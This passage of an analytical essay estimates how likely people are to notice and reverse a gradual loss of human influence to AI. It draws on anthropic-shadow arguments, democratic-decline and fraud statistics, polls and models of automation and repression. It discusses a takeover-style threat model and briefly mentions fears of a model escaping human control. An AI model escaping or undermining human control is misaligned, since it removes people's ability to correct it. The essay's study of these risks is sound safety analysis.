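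Kemp left out 30 societies, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states. The list also excludes city-states and all stateless peoples, so it could not have included the Khoikhoi. The study also omitted the most recent states, partly because they still exist, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). Leaving them out, instead of treating them as censored cases, makes states look shorter-lived than they are.

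### Catastrophes that nobody could look back on

Historians may find more Hohokam villages or Company papers, but they could never find a past event that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this gap in the record makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50. Historians would therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. Historians who took 9 percent as the chance of an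 eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general, if *P* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* the chance that observers survive it, the share of surviving observers who find one in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

When humans have no chance of surviving a type of event (*Q* = 0), no observer finds one in the human past, however common such events are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in probability estimates based on history for events certain to cause extinction. They recommend evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as a count of the asteroids that now cross Earth's orbit.

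### Survival as evidence of safety

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the bias disappears once people use all their evidence. He agrees that long-term survivors find fewer catastrophes in their record than they would expect from the true rate. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that people look back over *n* periods and find *k* eruptions, all of which they survived. The probability of that exact history is

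*P*ᵏ × (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ.

The last term does not depend on *P*, so it does not affect which estimate of *P* fits best. The rest is the formula for a coin that landed heads *k* times in *n* tosses, and the best-fitting value of *P* is *k*/*n*. With one eruption in 11 periods, the observed rate is 9 percent. That history is about 72 times as probable if the true chance is 9 percent as if it is 50 percent, because at 50 percent people would almost certainly have died out.

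Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on the Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because he chose them for being alive. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Defenders of the anthropic shadow think humanity resembles the people he sought out. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argue that if intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, observers will always find themselves on a planet that was lucky for that long, however often disasters strike. Thomas replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. He argues that a Martian who learned Earth's history should estimate the same risk from its volcanoes as people on Earth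 should, even though she was never in danger from them.

Thomas has the stronger argument about rates. In the example of the 1,000 planets, 9 percent is the correct probability that an eruption has happened in one's own past. It is too low as a forecast only if someone treats a single period as enough to reveal the risk. The central question is still whether survivors should count their own existence as evidence, because with enough planets somebody would survive even an extreme danger. Thomas's result also requires a long record, since people exposed to a danger for only a few periods learn little from having survived it.

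### People who survive without power

Ćirković and colleagues count a catastrophe as existential if it either wipes out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. A lasting, worldwide loss of human influence would fit the second description. But the selection effect comes from the absence of observers, and people could survive such a loss. The table applies the formula to a catastrophe with a true chance of 50 percent.

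| Chance that observers remain | Share of observers who find the event in their past |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

If everyone survives, the bias is gone. People living under a worldwide loss of power that began centuries ago could read about how it started, so the lack of any such event in the historical record is good evidence that none has happened. (A loss that is only now beginning could still escape notice.)

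To document a harm, survivors would also need archives, time to study them and the freedom to publish. Khoikhoi descendants survived, yet for generations other people wrote most of their history. If people lost influence to AI and also lost control over records and education, the chance that anyone could find out what had happened and say so might be well below 100 percent. Even then, powerlessness would be a bigger problem than any remaining bias, because people might have a complete account of how they lost control and still be unable to correct the harm.

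The clean record is also evidence only about how often a worldwide loss of influence begins, not about how often people reverse one. If 25 decades of industrial history have passed without such a loss, and each decade carried the same risk, that risk could still be as high as 11 percent a decade at the 95 percent confidence level. This limit comes from a period when firms and governments needed people, so it may not apply if they no longer do.

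Those 25 decades provide no information about the chance of reversal, because no such loss occurred during them. They would look the same whether people could reverse nine in ten such losses or one in a hundred. Evidence about reversal has to come from smaller losses, such as those of the Khoikhoi, where the people who lost power were also the least able to leave a record of what they tried.

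## Working out a rate and applying it to AI

A lasting correction takes three steps: people have to notice the harm in time, correct it, and keep it from coming back. The chance that all three happen is

P(noticed in time) × P(corrected | noticed) × P(lasting | corrected),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the formula holds even if the steps influence one another. It leaves out harms that end by luck before anybody notices them.

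### From 2 to 52 percent

The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest figures from the studies of corporate fraud and democratic decline. Nobody has measured an upper figure for the share of harms that people notice, so the 90 percent is an assumption.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed in time | 33% (corporate frauds) | 90% (assumed) | 2.7 |
| Corrected, given noticed | 48% (declines since 1900) | 70% (declines since 1994) | 1.5 |
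| Lasting, given corrected | 10.5% (recoveries since 1994) | 81.8% (recoveries before 1994) | 7.8 |
| All three | 2% | 52% | 31 |

This range is not an estimate of how likely people are to correct a loss of influence to AI. The rates used to calculate it come from American companies, countries of every kind, and countries that regained democracy, and multiplying rates from different populations does not give the rate for any of them. The range is also so wide that we can conclude little from the record.

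The calculation also counts any overlooked declines twice. It multiplies by the chance of noticing a decline, but the 48 and 70 percent already include declines that people overlooked, because V-Dem's experts score a decline whether or not citizens noticed it at the time. The high figure combines the reversal rate since 1994 with the durability of recoveries before 1994, and no period had both. If both rates come from the same period, the last two steps give 34 percent before 1994 (42 percent times 81.8 percent) and 7 percent since.

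Most of the spread comes from the last step, so better evidence on how long corrections last would narrow the range more than better evidence on how often people notice harms.

Following one group of countries through both correction and relapse avoids the multiplication. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) identifies 25 countries where elected governments had gradually eroded democracy since 1990. Four recovered their original quality of democracy, but three of those recoveries, including Poland's and Guatemala's, are less than five years old. The rate of lasting correction is therefore 4 percent so far. It will be 16 percent if the three recent recoveries hold, and could rise further if more countries recover. These figures are more relevant to AI than V-Dem's count, which includes coups and invasions, because gradual erosion is more like a slow harm. However, 25 countries is a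 small sample.

Even within V-Dem's data, the rate depends on which declines are counted. In their brief for the V-Dem Institute, Nord and Lindberg report that countries reversed 42 percent of the declines that began in democracies in the last 30 years, compared with the 70 percent for finished declines in countries of all kinds. Summaries can also misreport a rate. Capacity4dev's *U-turns*, a summary on a European Commission website, gives the brief's long-run rate of 46 percent as covering 1990 to 2023, but the brief says 1900 to 2023. Readers of the summary would mistake an average over more than a century for a recent rate.

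### Whether people have already noticed

Researchers have described the loss of influence to AI in detail, and many people worry about AI, so perhaps this harm already counts as noticed. If so, the first step is certain and the range becomes 5 to 57 percent.

Many Americans share this worry. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September and found that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The worry predates the autumn's election campaign. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent gave a similar answer in February.

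But people can worry about the speed of AI without having noticed this harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job. About eight in ten adults told the pollsters that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, which sounds closer to this harm. But the usual fear is that a powerful model will escape human control and hurt people, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

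Corporate fraud shows the difference between knowing that a problem exists and detecting particular cases of it. Investors in 2001 knew that some companies cheated, but not which ones, and about two thirds of frauds went undetected. General worry about AI is like knowing that fraud exists. Someone able to act also needs evidence that people are losing influence over a particular institution, and needs it while action can still work. Researchers could look for this evidence in the share of a government's revenue that comes from wages, for example, or in how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. This loss of influence may be easier to detect than fraud, because managers hide fraud, while companies often advertise that they are replacing staff with AI.

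People may also notice a loss of control and accept it. President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador has encroached on the legislature and the courts, and since 2022 has used a state of emergency to imprison alleged gang members without due process. Bianchi and colleagues report that his approval ratings have stayed above 80 percent. Many voters evidently think safety from gangs is worth losing these protections, and people might similarly give up influence to AI in return for cheap services or higher incomes.

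Most Americans seem to want the government to act on AI, but they don't know whom to trust with it. In the September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump opposes one because he fears it would give China an advantage. Public worry is therefore better evidence that people will notice the harm than that they will correct it.

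### How much time there is

A correction rate measured over decades can be far too high for a harm that people must correct within a few years. Suppose that people have a 5 percent chance of correcting a harm in each year that it continues. The chance that they correct it within *t* years is

1 − 0.95ᵗ,

which is 64 percent over 20 years but only 23 percent over five.

The yearly chance of correction is unlikely to stay constant. It may start low, while scientists gather evidence and opponents organise, or start high and fall as people get used to the damage. The table shows three invented patterns with the same 20-year result.

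| Yearly chance of correction | Corrected within 5 years | Corrected within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for five years, then 6.3% | 5% | 64% |
| 5% throughout | 23% | 64% |
| 10% for five years, then 3.3% | 41% | 64% |

An analyst who knows only the 20-year figure can't tell which five-year figure applies. Democratic declines seem closest to the last pattern. Nord and colleagues found that the average turnaround came about five years after the decline began, whereas a constant 5 percent chance a year implies an average wait of 20 years. Their five-year rule leaves out slow recoveries, though. Ozone depletion looks more like the first pattern, since 13 years passed between the chemists' warning and the treaty.

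For AI, the deadline may depend more on a point of no return than on a number of years. In 39 of the 44 cases in which a democracy declined and later reversed the decline, it passed through a period of autocracy first. If people who lost control to AI could not get it back, corrections like those 39 would come too late.

The rate of correction before breakdown is much lower. *How democracies prevail* (2021) found that only one democracy in five averts a breakdown once a decline has begun, and Nord and Lindberg's later brief puts the figure at 11 percent. Using 11 to 20 percent for the second step cuts the range for a harm that people have noticed from 5–57 percent to about 1–16 percent. The new range still comes from multiplying mismatched rates, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether the loss can be undone.

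### Needing several corrections

Society may also need more than one correction, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Suppose there are five such harms, that each has a 56 percent chance of correction, the rate from the list of 1990s worries, and that the outcomes are independent. People then correct all five only

0.56⁵ = 5.5 percent

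of the time. With three harms instead of five, the figure is 18 percent.

The independence assumption is doubtful. If all five harms had the same cause and people corrected either all of them or none, the chance of correcting all five would be 56 percent, ten times the chance if the harms were independent. But the chance of correcting none would also rise, from 1.6 to 44 percent. Assuming independence can therefore understate the chance of complete success and, even more, of complete failure.

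Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area spread to others, which also changes the chance of correcting the loss in each area. Suppose the chance of correcting the loss in the economy is 56 percent. If people succeed, their chance of correcting the loss in the state is also 56 percent, but if they fail, it drops to 20 percent because companies use their profits to influence politicians. The chance of correcting both is 31 percent, the same as if the two were independent with a 56 percent chance each. The chance of correcting neither is 35 percent, up from 19 percent if they were independent.

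It also matters whether people need to correct every harm. If control of the state alone would let them repair the rest, one success might be enough, and the chance of correcting at least one of five independent harms is 98 percent. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would keep control of any one system for long while losing control of the others. Anyone who cites the 5.5 percent figure still needs to explain why a single failure would be fatal.

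### Reasons to expect better

Institutions can learn from failures elsewhere. In 2024 Germany wrote the structure of its constitutional court into its constitution, including the judges' 12-year terms, so a government now needs a two-thirds majority in parliament to change it. Norway has also amended its constitution to protect its judges. Both countries acted before losing anything, and a loss of influence to AI might require this kind of correction. Most of the democracies that stopped a decline before a breakdown did so in the last 30 years, which is also encouraging. But Bianchi and colleagues, who describe the German and Norwegian reforms, say that strikingly few governments have reviewed their own defences.

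People may also mobilise before the harm is far advanced because, as Jedlička points out, they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Fear of losing influence to AI could similarly set off strikes, new parties or a split between countries long before the technology made such a loss possible. There are signs of this in the United States. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* says the November midterms exposed growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley's vision of the future. It also asks whether the Democrats will challenge the industry or only offer it a more acceptable way forward. Jedlička's argument also allows for bad outcomes, because opponents mobilise too and early choices can become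 hard to reverse.

AI itself may help people detect harms. A regulator could use it to read every company's accounts instead of a sample, or to compare thousands of official decisions and find where human judgment has stopped making a difference. If such tools raised the chance of noticing a harm from 33 to 90 percent, the overall rate would be 2.7 times as high. It still could not exceed the rate for harms that people have already noticed, which is 5 to 57 percent. The companies and governments losing the most human oversight might also control the tools.

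### Reasons to expect worse

The main reason to adjust the rate downward for AI is that people may lose the leverage they had in past corrections. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have revoked rights and committed genocide without AI. But those societies still relied on people, so a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse, a limit that AI could remove.

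Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model one way this could happen. Companies automate to raise profits, which shifts income from workers to the owners of capital and makes a revolt more likely. Each worker decides whether to join a revolt with only an imperfect idea of how many others must join for it to succeed. If it succeeds, the owners lose their capital permanently. Each company ignores the small amount that its own automation adds to this risk, so together they automate more than the owners as a group would want.

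A state that represents the owners can limit automation, repress workers, or fund public services that workers would lose by revolting. The services must become more generous as automation increases, while repression costs a fixed share of national output. For example, if repression always costs 10 percent of output and adequate services cost 5 percent at first and 15 percent later, the state will start with services and switch to repression. Repression then makes it safe to automate further.

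In the model, the state comes to prefer repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital. The result holds even if companies can also create new kinds of work for people. If the country starts as a democracy, growing automation gives the owners a reason to support a coup.

This theoretical result depends on its assumptions, especially that the state serves the owners of capital. It still weakens the argument from mobilisation, because a government that fears an uprising may respond with force instead of a remedy. The exception for a weak threat is not reassuring, since a government with little to fear from its people also has little reason to make concessions. Many governments have already made organised resistance harder. Bianchi and colleagues report that 130 countries passed laws or policies restricting non-governmental organisations between 1990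 and 2024.

Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that societies have become worse at absorbing technological shocks in general. They say people find destructive uses for a new technology before constructive ones, because breaking things is easier than building them, and that laws, norms and treaties then contain the damage. They count nuclear technology as a shock that institutions mostly handled. But they argue that new technologies now arrive faster and that institutions have become weaker and more rigid, and they cite the damage from social media and junk food as evidence.

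This argument's point about speed is plausible even if institutions are as good as ever. If they take 30 years to absorb each shock, they deal with about one at a time when shocks arrive every 30 years, and about three at a time when shocks arrive every ten.

The evidence that institutions have weakened is less convincing. Gabe and Shimi compare a technology that societies have had 80 years to control with newer ones that societies have had less time to control. Even if institutions were as strong as before, societies would seem to have absorbed recent shocks less well, just as recent harms are less likely to have been corrected yet. Gabe and Shimi also drew their examples from memory rather than from a list of technologies compiled without regard to outcome.

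Evidence from the labour market suggests that the speed of adjustment depends partly on the technology. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue that economies adjust slowly when an innovation favours work that needs very different skills from other jobs, because older workers find it hard to switch and much of the change has to wait for younger people to enter the workforce. This supports concern about technologies that demand unfamiliar skills, but not the idea that societies are getting steadily worse at adapting, and it covers jobs rather than laws or political power. The economic historian Joel Mokyr shares some of Gabe and Shimi's concern about institutions. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, he worries less about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

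The reasons to adjust downward look stronger, because a loss of leverage would also weaken mobilisation, the main reason for optimism. Nobody knows how large the adjustment should be, but analysts can at least apply each reason just once, to the step it affects. For example, someone who thinks lost leverage would halve the chance of correcting a noticed harm would lower the range from 5–57 percent to about 2.5–29 percent.

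### When a mechanism should outweigh a base rate

Suppose that 95 percent of patients with some infection recover when doctors give them an antibiotic. If a test shows that a new patient has a resistant strain, that rate no longer applies to them, however many patients it is based on, because the earlier patients recovered thanks to a drug that will not work against this strain. A doctor who only suspects resistance should still give the old rate some weight.

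The same reasoning applies to AI. Let *b* be the base rate of correction, *r* the rate if people have lost their leverage, and *m* the probability that corrections depend on leverage and that AI will remove it. The combined estimate is

(1 − *m*) × *b* + *m* × *r*.

With an invented base rate of 40 percent and a rate of 5 percent without leverage, someone who puts *m* at 50 percent should expect a correction about 23 percent of the time, and someone who puts it at 90 percent should expect one 8.5 percent of the time. Evidence about the mechanism should therefore count for more than the base rate when there is good reason to think that the mechanism explains the past successes and is missing from the new case. This evidence also deserves more weight when the base rate is uncertain, as it is here.

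A forecast can be plausible and still be wrong. People who worried in the 1990s about running out of oil had a sensible reason, since the supply is finite, but they did not foresee how much companies would extract from shale. People who forecast disempowerment by AI could likewise overlook a response that nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers could test the role of leverage with existing data. If leverage matters as much as Kulveit and colleagues believe, countries whose rulers live off oil revenue should reverse democratic declines less often than countries whose rulers depend on taxes, after allowing for differences in wealth and earlier experience of democracy. A large gap would justify a high value of *m*, and no gap would be a serious problem for their argument. Even a large gap would not show that AI will remove people's leverage, because that depends on how far AI replaces their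 work.

### A checklist for lists of corrected harms

Six questions expose most of the weaknesses in a list of corrected harms:

1. Does the writer claim that correction is possible, or that it is likely?
2. Who chose the cases, and did they know the outcomes?
3. How many similar harms remain uncorrected, and how many might nobody have noticed?
4. What counted as a correction, and by what deadline?
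5. Have the corrections lasted?
6. Would whatever produced them still work for the new harm?

Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* describes a suitable list to try them on. Six V-Dem researchers selected eight countries that had halted or reversed a democratic decline: Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. They used these cases to illustrate how people can stop such declines. That is mainly a claim about what is possible, so eight successes are enough to support it.

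The list would be poor evidence that reversal is likely, because the researchers chose the countries for their outcomes. They also reported that 42 other countries were becoming less democratic. The correction rate can't be calculated as eight out of 50, or 16 percent, because the eight successes had accumulated over several years and the 42 declines were unfinished. V-Dem scores almost every country, so few declines are likely to be missing from its data. On the fourth question, the list combines countries that regained what they had lost with countries that only stopped losing more, and the summary gives no deadline.

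At least five of the eight countries relapsed to some degree within a few years of their corrections. By the end of 2025, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova and Zambia had lost ground again, and South Korea was still recovering from another decline.

The researchers credit the reversals to limits on executive power, mass mobilisation, changes of government, oppositions that united with civil society, and support from abroad. If people worldwide lost influence to AI, support from abroad would be impossible, and the other factors could be weaker.
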